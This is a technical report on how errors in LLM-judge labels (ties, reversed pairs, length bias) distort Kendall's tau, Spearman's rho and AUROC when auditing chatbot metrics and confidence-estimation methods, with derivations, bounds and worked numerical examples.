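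Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured ties. They had LLMs score pairs of answers where the preferred one was known, first from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. On the longer scale, Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but its pair accuracy stayed at 72%, so its misordering rate must have risen from about 10% to 16%. The model broke the ties almost as a coin flip would. GPT-4o tied slightly more pairs on the longer scale (20% against 17%), presumably because it kept giving the same few scores.

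### Single answers, pairs and lists

Scoring answers one at a time takes one LLM call per answer and rates each answer's absolute quality, which an audit needs to measure the share of acceptable answers. But the LLM tends to give similar scores to answers that people can tell apart. Comparing answers in pairs makes the LLM look for a difference, but doesn't directly show how good either answer is.

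In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested both single scoring and direct comparison on pairs of chatbot replies, one that used the user's history correctly and one with a deliberate mistake. When LLMs scored each reply separately, they ordered 63.0% of the pairs correctly, tied 35.9% and reversed about 1%. When they compared the two replies directly, in both orders of presentation, they were right 89.0% of the time and chose the same reply in both orders for 90.5% of pairs. If a changed verdict counts as a tie, direct comparison produced fewer ties (9.5%) but more reversals (about 6%).

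The pairwise format can also produce many ties of its own. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose the more relevant of two search results. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the verdict flipped. Tie rates ran from about 24% to 45%, while the models preferred the worse result in both orders for only 4% to 10% of pairs. (The lowest tie rate looks like a misprint, since that model's consistent verdicts add up to 70%, leaving 30% for ties.)

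Showing each pair in only one order hides this problem. Qwen, for example, flipped on 45.4% of the pairs in one dataset and was consistently wrong on 4.0%. With a single, randomly chosen order, every flipped pair would have an even chance of being wrong, so t would be 0 and e about 27%. Pair accuracy would be the same on average, but the labels wouldn't show which verdicts depended on position. A fixed order is worse, because if one system's answers always come first, a judge that prefers the first position will favor that system.

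Irrelevant features of an answer affect pairwise comparisons more than single scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added features that LLM judges favor but that don't improve an answer. About 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of the preferences implied by single scores.

Errors also depend on how far apart the two items are. In *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules scored higher on properties such as solubility, and checked its choices against measured values. The model had to choose, so t was 0, and e fell from roughly 50%, near chance, on the closest pairs to about 35% on the widest gaps. Predicting chemistry is much harder than rating chatbot answers, so the pattern matters more here than the figures.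 Yu and colleagues similarly found that ties became more common as the results got closer in relevance. Even so, the models flipped on nearly a third of the pairs that set a top-graded result against an irrelevant one. A validation sample of mostly easy pairs would understate both e and t.

Comparing each of the 10,000 answers with ten others, in both orders, takes 100,000 calls, while scoring each answer once takes 10,000. The extra calls may be worthwhile with stronger models. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate with pairs and 88.0% with single scores, while smaller models often did better with single scores.

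An auditor can lower the cost of labelling by putting many answers into one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that labelling 25 texts per prompt on four variables together reduces 400,000 calls to 4,000 and cuts token costs by over 80%. On 3,962 expert-coded tweets, six of eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-text accuracy in batches of up to 100.

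However, average accuracy can hide changes in individual labels. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that shuffling items into new batches changed 14.8% of decisions for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 10.1% for models with 14 to 32 billion. A majority vote over fifteen different batchings still didn't reproduce the verdicts the models gave when judging items one at a time. An auditor who uses batches should assign items to them at random, because sorting items by the metric's score could make the effect of neighbouring answers depend on that score.

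### Repeated sampling

Running the same prompt several times and averaging the ratings reduces random error. It also breaks ties, since two answers that both got a 4 on one run may average 3.6 and 4.2 over five runs.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. For each model, this rate exceeded 20% on eight pairs, but the verdict never changed on at least eight others. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run result. The pairs were deliberately close. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes reflect position rather than chance.

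The models kept picking winners even though the scores they gave the two answers separately differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Forcing a choice between nearly equal answers can produce a reversed preference where a tie was possible.

Combining more runs, or voting over differently worded prompts, brings the result closer to the model's typical label, which may still be wrong. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), going from one prompt to ten raised a measure of GPT-4o mini's consistency from 0.71 to 0.95, but the labels didn't necessarily become more correct.

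### Label probabilities or only the top label

Before an LLM outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. If we keep only the most likely rating, the answers tie at 4. If we average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the answers score 3.6 and 4.1.

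Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on the 1–9 scale. Averages almost never tie exactly, so t is close to zero:

| Model | Rating used | t | e | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Top label | 17% | 8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | Average over probabilities | about 0 | 12% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Top label | 35% | 10% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average over probabilities | about 0 | 21% | 79.3% |

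The averages ordered about 70% of the formerly tied pairs correctly, which raised pair accuracy. They reversed the other 30%, so e rose too.

Asking the model to explain itself before giving a rating made the probabilities less informative, because the model then put most of the probability on one label. With averaging, Llama's accuracy was 72.7% when it explained first and 79.3% when it didn't. Wang and colleagues tried only one explain-first prompt per format, on models from 2024, so this may not hold for current models trained to reason at length.

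A high probability is also weak evidence that a label is right. In about 75% of the pairs where order changed the verdict, the models Yu and colleagues tested gave more than 95% probability to each of the contradictory answers. Dropping low-probability labels would have left most of these pairs in the data.

Some providers don't return label probabilities. Averaging the labels from repeated runs at the model's normal sampling settings estimates these probabilities, but costs more. When a provider does return them, they take almost no space to store and can make a later correction with human labels more efficient.

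## How misordered labels change a rank correlation

The misordering rate and the tie rate measure how often an LLM gets a pair of answers wrong, but the effect of these errors on τ depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Reversing a concordant pair lowers τ, and reversing a discordant pair raises it. Two LLMs with the same misordering rate can therefore change τ in opposite directions.

### Reversals without ties

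Suppose no two answers tie on the metric, the human ratings or the LLM's ratings. Call the τ between the metric and the human ratings the true τ. Let p_c be the share of pairs that are concordant under the human ratings and p_d the share that are discordant. The two shares add to 1 and p_c − p_d = τ, so p_c = (1 + τ)/2.

If the LLM reverses a share e_c of the concordant pairs and a share e_d of the discordant ones, the concordant share under its ratings is p_c(1 − e_c) + p_d·e_d, and the discordant share is p_d(1 − e_d) + p_c·e_c. Subtracting gives

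measured τ = τ − 2(p_c·e_c − p_d·e_d)

The 2 is there because a reversed pair leaves one count and joins the other. The overall misordering rate is e = p_c·e_c + p_d·e_d. If the errors are unrelated to the metric, in the sense that both kinds of pair reverse at the same rate, the formula simplifies to

measured τ = (1 − 2e) × true τ

This effect is called attenuation. With e = 0.15, the magnitude of τ falls by 30%, but its sign stays the same for any e below 0.5.

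Errors related to the metric can do much more. Take 1,000 pairs with a true τ of 0.20, so 600 are concordant and 400 discordant, and let the LLM reverse 150 of them:

| Which pairs the LLM reverses | Concordant pairs reversed | Discordant pairs reversed | Resulting counts | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally (e_c = e_d = 0.15) | 90 | 60 | 570 and 430 | 0.14 |
| Mostly discordant (e_c = 0.05, e_d = 0.30) | 30 | 120 | 690 and 310 | 0.38 |
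| Only concordant (e_c = 0.25, e_d = 0) | 150 | 0 | 450 and 550 | −0.10 |

Pair accuracy is 0.85 in every row. But depending on the row, the company would conclude that its metric correlates weakly with human judgement, correlates nearly twice as strongly as it really does, or tends to give worse answers slightly higher scores.

A metric and an LLM that both favor long answers can produce the 0.38. In a discordant pair, the answer that people like less is often the longer one, so the LLM will often rank the two answers as the metric does. In a concordant pair, favoring length usually leads the LLM to the answer that people prefer, so the LLM reverses few of these pairs.

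The formula can be rearranged to separate attenuation from the score-related part of the error:

measured τ = (1 − 2e)τ + (1 − τ²)(e_d − e_c)

In the table, e_d and e_c differ by 0.25 in one direction or the other, which moves the measured τ up or down by 0.24 from the attenuated 0.14. The shift is nearly as large as the gap because 1 − τ² is close to 1 for a weak metric. A useless metric with a true τ of 0 would have a measured τ equal to the gap.

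It is tempting to correct for label error by dividing the measured τ by 1 − 2e. That works if both kinds of pair reverse at the same rate. In the second row of the table, it would turn 0.38 into 0.54, even further from the true 0.20. Before making this correction, an auditor needs estimates of e_c and e_d, which require human labels for a sample of answers. (AUROC responds to label errors in much the same way.)

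### Ties and the pair-accuracy bound

Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, define τ in a way that allows for ties. Each pair contributes +1 if the two variables order it the same way, −1 if they order it in opposite ways, and 0 if either variable ties it. τ is the average contribution, which is the tau-a described earlier. An LLM tie changes a pair's contribution by 1, while a reversal changes it by 2. So if ties and reversals each affect concordant and discordant pairs at equal rates,

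measured tau-a = (1 − t − 2e) × true τ = (2 × pair accuracy − 1) × true τ

When the rates differ, the errors can partly cancel out or all push the same way. In the worst case, the changes add up to t + 2e, which gives a limit on the bias:

|measured tau-a − true τ| ≤ 2 × (1 − pair accuracy)

The four-answer example from the start of the report reaches this limit in both directions. Both LLMs had a pair accuracy of 11/12, so the limit is 0.17. One LLM's labels raised tau-a from 0.67 to 0.83, and the other's lowered it to 0.50.

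The table below shows the values the formulas allow when the true τ is 0.20. The last two rows use the median and best pair accuracies that Lyu and Thompson found for LLM ratings of work tasks.

| Pair accuracy | Measured τ if errors are unrelated to the metric | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
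| 0.658 | 0.06 | −0.48 | 0.88 |
| 0.631 | 0.05 | −0.54 | 0.94 |

The last two rows are somewhat pessimistic because only one worker rated each answer, so some of the disagreement is that worker's noise. They also apply only to pairs of answers to the same task. Still, an LLM pair accuracy near 0.65 could be consistent with almost any τ.

An auditor can also use the bound to estimate the true τ from the measured one. If the measured τ is 0.38 and the pair accuracy is 0.85, the true τ lies between 0.08 and 0.68, apart from sampling error. The true τ has the same sign as the measured τ whenever the measured τ is further from zero than 2 × (1 − pair accuracy).

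Pair accuracy skips pairs that people tie, but if the LLM puts those pairs in order, they count towards τ. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses a distance between rankings that accounts for these pairs, adding 1 for every reversed pair and 0.5 for every pair that only one of the rankings ties. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports a proof by Fagin et al. that the distance between two rankings is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If the metric has no ties, tau-a is 1 minus twice the metric's distance from the labels, with distance expressed as a share of all pairs. Replacing human labels with LLM labels therefore can't change tau-a by more than twice the distance between the two sets of labels, expressed the same way.

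If people tie a share h of all pairs, and the LLM orders a share s of those, the limit on the bias becomes

2(1 − h)(1 − pair accuracy) + h·s

If human ratings are spread evenly over five levels, h is 0.2. Suppose the auditor averages the LLM's ratings over its label probabilities, so almost no answers tie and s is close to 1. Tau-a could then be 0.20 too high or too low, even with perfect pair accuracy. It would be too high if, for example, the LLM rated the longer of two answers higher when humans rated them equally, and the metric also rose with length. If the LLM's choices in these pairs are unrelated to the metric, their effects cancel out and tau-a stays the same.

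Tau-b partly compensates for ties. If only the LLM's labels contain ties, and errors are unrelated to the metric, tau-b is multiplied by (1 − t − 2e)/√(1 − t). In Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, averaging over label probabilities raised pair accuracy from 84% to 88%. This would raise the factor from 0.68 to 0.76 for tau-a but only from about 0.75 to 0.76 for tau-b, because tau-b already makes up for most of the ties.

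Pohle and colleagues also discuss Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (C − D)/(C + D), which drops tied pairs. This is harmless if the metric does equally well on tied and untied pairs. In the four-answer example it doesn't, and gamma is 1.00 for one LLM and 0.60 for the other, against a true τ of 0.67.

### From wrong ratings to wrong pairs

Validation studies often report how many ratings match the human rating exactly, but that figure is a poor guide to τ. A single one-step error creates ties between answers that people rated differently and breaks ties between answers they rated the same, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

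Suppose people's ratings are spread evenly over five levels and the LLM gets a random 30% of them wrong. Its errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, except at the ends of the scale, where only one direction is possible.

| | Wrong ratings are off by one step | Wrong ratings are off by two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with people | 70% | 70% |
| Misordering rate (e) | 1.4% | 15.0% |
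| Tie rate (t) | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Pair accuracy | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Human-tied pairs that the LLM orders | 45% | 43% |
| Spearman's ρ with human ratings | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Two-step errors cause eleven times as many reversals as one-step errors, even when exact agreement is the same. Xu and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate ordered labels with weighted kappa or mean squared error, which penalize larger errors more heavily. Either metric would distinguish these two LLMs, which have the same accuracy.

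An LLM that rates every item too low by the same amount doesn't reverse the order of any pair, but it can create ties at the bottom of the scale. If human ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, an LLM that rates everything one point too low ties 10% of the pairs that people rated differently, and one that rates everything two points too low ties 30%.

A judge that is harsher or more lenient towards only some answers can change how the answers rank. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge rated text written with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and text written with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but larger differences would reorder answers across the two groups.

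Suppose half of the chatbot's answers use bullet points and the LLM rates those one point too high. This ignores the top of the scale, where ratings can't go any higher. Half of all pairs then contain one bulleted answer and one plain one. In 16% of these mixed pairs, people rate the plain answer exactly one point higher, and the LLM rates the two equally. In another 20%, people rate the two equally, and the LLM rates the bulleted one higher. Tau-a rises by 0.09 if the metric prefers the bulleted answer in three-quarters of these affected pairs, and falls by 0.09 if it prefers the plain answer in three-quarters of them.

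### When random errors shrink τ

Random errors in individual ratings usually shrink τ, but often by less than multiplying it by 1 − 2e would. They mostly reverse close pairs, where a metric also tends to do worst, so these reversals lower τ less than reversing randomly chosen pairs would.

Kitagawa and colleagues express this by giving each pair its own factor, 1 minus twice the chance that noise reverses the pair. In the example below, half of the pairs are close in quality and half are far apart. The LLM reverses 30% of the close pairs at random and none of the others, so e is always 0.15. The true τ is always 0.20, but the contributions of the close and far pairs to it vary.

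| Close pairs the metric gets right | Far pairs the metric gets right | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.14 |
| 55% | 65% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.26 |

Only the first row follows the (1 − 2e) formula. In the third row, the metric orders close pairs no better than chance, so noise in those pairs doesn't lower τ. In the last row, it orders close pairs worse than chance, so random noise raises τ. An auditor who divided by 0.7 there would report 0.37.

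Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a positive τ stays positive and doesn't increase when an LLM's ratings replace human ones. In their basic model, the LLM's rating is the human rating plus a constant and some noise, and the noise is independent of both the human rating and the metric. The result holds however large the noise is, provided that for any two levels of human rating, the metric is at least as likely to prefer the better answer as the worse one. A metric that rewards quality up to a point but penalizes the very best answers would break this condition. If the metric is also measured with noise, that noise must be independent of the noise in the ratings and must not make the metric more likely to pick the better answer.

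The result also holds when the LLM makes some systematic errors. It may overrate poor answers and underrate good ones, as long as its average rating still rises with the human rating and the remaining noise is independent. It may also spread its ratings over a wider or narrower range than humans do.

Swedish income records show how large attenuation can be in real data. For 36,135 father-son pairs, Kitagawa and colleagues compared long-run incomes with incomes from a single year, which are a noisy substitute. Using one year for both generations lowered τ from 0.18 to 0.14 and ρ from 0.26 to 0.21. The theory was a useful approximation even though its assumption that errors are independent of true incomes didn't quite hold.

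The proofs assume that exact ties never happen. This is a reasonable approximation for incomes, which are close to continuous, but a fifth of all pairs tie when five-point ratings are evenly spread. The noise also can't be fully independent of the true rating, because a true 5 can only be mislabeled as something lower. For five-point labels, the conditions above therefore indicate when attenuation is likely but don't guarantee it. The pair-counting formulas still hold, since they apply to any labels.

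Rounding to five levels by itself lowers the correlation slightly. In the simulations in *smartcor* (2026), normally distributed variables with an underlying correlation of 0.8 had a Spearman's ρ of about 0.76 once one variable was cut into categories. Without rounding, ρ would be 0.79, so the categories lower it by only about 0.03. Ties also affect the usual significance tests for τ and ρ, which assume continuous data. Pohle and colleagues provide versions that allow for ties, with R code.

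### Errors that follow the metric

For small errors, Kitagawa and colleagues derive an approximation that includes correlated errors:

measured τ ≈ τ + A·σ_X² + B·σ_Y² + 8·f·r·σ_X·σ_Y

Here σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the errors in the score and in the label, and r is the correlation between the two errors. The density f measures how often two items are nearly tied on both variables. A and B depend on the true distribution, and under the conditions for attenuation they pull τ towards zero. The last term is positive whenever the errors are positively correlated, even if the true association is zero. The formula for ρ has the same structure, with 12 in place of 8 and a density based on three items instead of two.

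This formula fits an audit in which the score is an imperfect measure of something else. Our auditor wants to know about the metric as it is, including any dependence on length, so σ_X is zero and the last term vanishes. The length problem then appears as label noise that isn't independent of the metric. The approximation doesn't cover such noise, which can have a much larger effect.

A calculation with normally distributed variables shows the difference between LLM error that is independent of the metric and LLM error that is completely determined by it. The true τ is 0.20, and the error's size is relative to the standard deviation of the human ratings.

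| Size of the error | Independent of the metric | Rises with the metric | Falls as the metric rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.13 |

Independent noise half as large as the spread of the ratings barely changes τ, while an error of the same size that follows the metric more than doubles τ. Halving the error reduces the bias from independent noise to between a quarter and a third of its original size, but it reduces the bias from error that follows the metric only to about half. A real LLM's errors will be a mixture of the two kinds, so these are the extremes. But switching to a somewhat more accurate LLM may leave most of the bias from error that follows the metric in place.

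Labels' agreement with human ratings can be a poor guide to how they correlate with another measure. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then computed τ between those ratings and expert ratings, and between those ratings and estimates of how much the teachers' students learned. LLMs that agreed more with the experts didn't agree more with the learning estimates, and for many of them the association with learning was more negative. Combining several models made that association worse, as we would expect if the models share errors. The learning estimates are noisy, and the experts watched videos while the LLMs read transcripts, so the comparison can't show exactly where the ratings went wrong.

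A harmless error is easily mistaken for a score-related one. *BenGER* correlated the LLM's error (its grade minus the average human grade) with three metrics that count the words a solution shares with a reference answer. Across 45 legal solutions, the correlations ranged from −0.43 to −0.54. This suggests that the LLM gave less credit for shared wording than people did, which would make the metrics look worse than they are.

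But an LLM that only compressed the grading scale would produce the same pattern. If it gave every solution half the human grade plus a constant, it would rank them all correctly, but its error would become more negative as the human grade rose. The error would then correlate negatively with any metric that tracks human grades, and these three metrics correlate with human grades at about 0.7. Comparing only solutions with the same human grade would avoid the problem.

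### Spearman's ρ

The misordering rate doesn't determine what happens to ρ, because ρ depends on how far items move in the ranking. *Biases in standard measures of intergenerational income dependence* (2015) therefore works with errors in ranks. These can't be independent of the true rank, since a labeller can't overrate the top item or underrate the bottom one. Under the assumptions of that analysis, noise in one variable multiplies ρ by the slope from a regression of the noisy rank on the true rank. Without ties, both sets of ranks have the same spread, so the slope is just the Spearman correlation between the LLM's labels and the human ones:

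measured ρ = ρ(metric, human) × ρ(LLM, human)

With a true ρ of 0.30 and an LLM–human correlation of 0.80, the auditor would measure 0.24. This holds only if the part of the LLM's ranks that the human ranks don't explain is uncorrelated with the metric's ranks. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general which distributions satisfy the model. They found no simple conditions under which noise must shrink ρ. Under the conditions above, they could guarantee the sign of ρ only when the measured τ is at least 1/3 in absolute value.

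If the unexplained part does correlate with the metric, the measured ρ can be as low as −0.33 or as high as 0.81 in this example. The general range is

ρ(metric, human) × ρ(LLM, human) ± √((1 − ρ(metric, human)²)(1 − ρ(LLM, human)²))

Here, the LLM–human correlation would have to exceed 0.95 before the sign was certain.

Ordinary correlations follow the same rule, so we can apply it to published results. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 LLMs answered a questionnaire about their own behavior, then 151 people and a panel of three LLM judges rated how the models actually behaved. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the human ratings correlated at 0.18 with the questionnaire and at 0.59 with the judges' ratings. If the judges' errors were unrelated to the questionnaire,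 the correlation between the questionnaire and the judges' ratings should be about 0.11, but it was 0.53.

Noise in the human ratings explains part of that gap, because it lowers both correlations used in the prediction. Contreras estimates the reliability of the human responsiveness scores at 0.47, and adjusting for this raises the prediction to about 0.23. That is still far below 0.53, but with only 25 models the estimates are imprecise, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

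He also found that the number of words in a model's responses correlated at 0.87 with the judges' verbosity ratings but only at 0.44 with people's. The human ratings had a reliability of just 0.31. The simple product rule predicts a correlation of 0.23 between word count and the judges' ratings, but adjusting for the noise in the human ratings raises the prediction to about 0.75. Most of the apparent inflation could therefore come from unreliable human labels rather than from judges relying too much on length.

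## Errors that follow the score being audited, as in tests of model confidence

The company in the running example may want to hold back answers that its chatbot probably got wrong. Many methods give each answer a confidence score for this purpose. The simplest multiplies the probabilities the chatbot assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote the answer. Others have the chatbot state its confidence as a number, or have it answer the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The auditor wants to know which method best separates right answers from wrong ones.

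Auditors usually test model confidence with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. To compute it, they need to know which answers are correct. Question-answering datasets supply a correct answer to each question, but a model may word it differently, such as "It's Paris, on the Seine" instead of "Paris", so auditors often have an LLM decide whether the two agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), for example, the LLM judge only compares the two answers and doesn't answer the question itself. The judge's verdict is the proxy label, and the human reference label is the verdict a person would reach from the same comparison.

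### Errors unrelated to confidence

Let A be the AUROC that human labels would give. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. Suppose the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence: among right answers, it errs as often on confident ones as on unconfident ones, and the same goes for wrong answers. If we draw one answer marked right and one marked wrong, there are four possibilities:

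| The answer marked right is really | The answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| right | right | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| wrong | right | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC − 1/2 = (1 − a − b)(A − 1/2)

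The judge from an earlier example accepted 5,400 of 6,000 right answers and 800 of 4,000 wrong ones, so a = 800/6,200 = 0.13, b = 600/3,800 = 0.16, and the factor is 0.71. A true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.64. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the methods keep their order as long as a and b add up to less than 1. But the gap between the two methods falls from 0.10 to 0.07, and the auditor would need roughly twice as many answers to detect it.

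The auditor can therefore pick the best method without knowing a or b. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) similarly reports that a developer can train a model to optimize AUROC on mislabelled data without knowing the error rates.

This only works within one set of answers, because a and b depend on how many answers are right. Suppose the same judge, still rejecting 10% of right answers and accepting 20% of wrong ones, labels a better chatbot that gets 95% of questions right. Most of the answers it marks wrong are now actually right, so b rises to 0.70 and the factor falls to 0.28. A true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as only 0.59. An auditor comparing the two chatbots would conclude that the better one has much less informative confidence scores, even if both have a true AUROC of 0.80.

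Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe AUROC as "noisy but unbiased" when errors are unrelated to the score. That is wrong about the value of AUROC unless the true AUROC is exactly 0.5. In their appendix, they derive the four-way split above and conclude that the measured AUROC is biased toward 0.5, but that the expected order of the methods is preserved.

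The appendix's formula is also easy to misapply, because it uses "TPR" (true positive rate) to mean the share of answers marked right that are right, or 1 − a. The term normally means the share of right answers that the judge marks right. For the better chatbot, plugging in the rates as normally defined would give a factor of 0.70 instead of 0.28.

When right and wrong answers are equally common and the judge flips a random share p of the labels, a and b both equal p. The formula then becomes measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p, the form Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect method would score 0.90 and a useless one would still score 0.50. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, call such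 noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers the best methods' scores the most.

They also give a limit for errors of any kind. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, label errors can move AUROC by at most twice the share of labels that are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, random errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74, but non-random errors could move it by up to 0.20. It would rise to 1.00 if a method gave a fifth of the right answers less confidence than any wrong answer and the other right answers more, and the judge marked exactly that fifth as wrong.

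### How one wrong label can make length look informative

Suppose an auditor has eight answers, four right and four wrong, with two long and two short answers in each group. The auditor tests length as a measure of uncertainty, counting shorter answers as more confident. Length is unrelated to correctness in this set, so its AUROC is 0.50.

If the judge marks one of the long right answers as wrong, three answers are labeled "right" (one long, two short) and five are labeled "wrong" (three long, two short). Of the 15 right-wrong pairs, length orders six correctly and two incorrectly, and the other seven are ties, so AUROC is (6 + 3.5)/15 = 0.63.

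| The judge's mistake | Correct labels | Measured AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Marks one long right answer wrong | 7 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Marks one short right answer wrong | 7 of 8 | 0.37 |

This can change which method ranks highest. In a large set of answers with the same proportions as the second row, a is 0 and b is 0.2. A confidence method with a true AUROC of 0.65 and scores unrelated to length would have a measured AUROC of 0.62. Length, which is useless as a confidence score, would rank above it with 0.63.

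When the judge marks a right answer wrong, that answer is no longer compared with the wrong answers and is instead compared with the other right answers. Both changes tend to raise AUROC if the answer's confidence is low and lower it if the confidence is high. The effects are reversed for a wrong answer marked right. As with τ, the judge's errors therefore help a method when they match its scores and hurt it when they don't.

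Evaluations of medical tests and other classifiers have the same problem when the reference standard is imperfect. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, the reference standard's errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the classifier's errors, but can make it look better if the two are strongly correlated. In simulated comparisons of two tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference standard's and the other test's didn't. An auditor comparing confidence methods should likewise worry most about a judge that tends to make the same errors as only some of them.

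### Length bias in published tests

Santilli and colleagues looked for this in practice by testing eight confidence methods on four models' answers to questions from four datasets. Each model had about 7 billion parameters. They labelled the answers in seven ways, some by counting the words an answer shared with the dataset's answer, some by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and some by using a language model as the judge. The ranking of the eight methods changed with the labelling.

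The word-counting labels favor short answers. ROUGE-L, a popular overlap score, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words aren't in the reference. Many studies count an answer as right only if it scores above 0.5, so they would mark the full sentence wrong.

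Several confidence methods also depend on length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower confidence, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. A right answer in a full sentence may therefore get both low confidence and the label "wrong", the mistake in the second row of the table. Consistent with this, Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone was competitive with proper confidence methods under word-overlap and embedding-based labels, but ranked last under labels from language models.

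Santilli and colleagues then had four people check each of 450 answers from one of the models. The language-model judges agreed with people most. The judges' scores also didn't vary with answer length, while ROUGE-L's fell as answers got longer. Santilli and colleagues conclude that auditors should use LLM judges where possible, since a judge that makes fewer errors can distort AUROC less. They add that auditors should check any judge against people before using it on a new task.

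The evidence for LLM judges is indirect, though. The 450 human labels show which judges agree with people, but Santilli and colleagues didn't use them to rank the confidence methods. Labels from a judge that agrees with people on most answers could still put the methods in the wrong order.

### How far the best method falls

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, made that comparison and also surveyed how often researchers check their judges. They found 67 relevant papers published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Sixty-one of these used automated labels, and only 14 of those (23%) validated them against human labels. The most common labeling method was an LLM judge, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers used word overlap. The most common statistic was AUROC, used in 40 papers.

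Label errors may still distort an audit even when a manual check finds few of them. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), which tests whether models can identify what kind of uncertainty they face, reports a manual check of 100 outputs that found one disagreement with the LLM judge. It concludes that the judge's errors don't materially affect its results. That is reasonable if the true error rate is near 1%, but one disagreement in 100 is also compatible with a rate of about 5%. In an AUROC audit with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, errors at that rate could change a method's score by as much as 0.1 in the worst case, which is more than the gap between many methods.

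Ilia and Aziz used four models and three sets of 100 factual questions, one of them made up of ambiguous questions. This gave 12 combinations of model and question set, each with 100 human-labelled answers. They ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC under the human labels, then repeated the ranking with automated judges ranging from exact word matching to GPT-5.4 mini. They grouped the judges by F1, a measure of agreement with the human labels, as good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) or bad (below 0.3).

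The table averages their results over the 12 combinations (11 for medium judges, since one combination had none).

| Method's true place among seven | AUROC with human labels | Change with good judges | Change with medium judges | Change with bad judges | Average place with good, medium and bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 | 1.7, 3.1, 4.4 |
| 4th | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 | 4.0, 4.3, 3.9 |
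| 7th | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 | 6.2, 4.9, 4.1 |

With good judges, the averages look much like ordinary attenuation. If every method's distance from 0.5 shrank by the same 14%, the three methods would lose 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. With bad judges, the best method is measured at about 0.65 and the worst at about 0.70. Shrinking every distance by a common factor could not reverse their order, so the errors must affect the methods differently.

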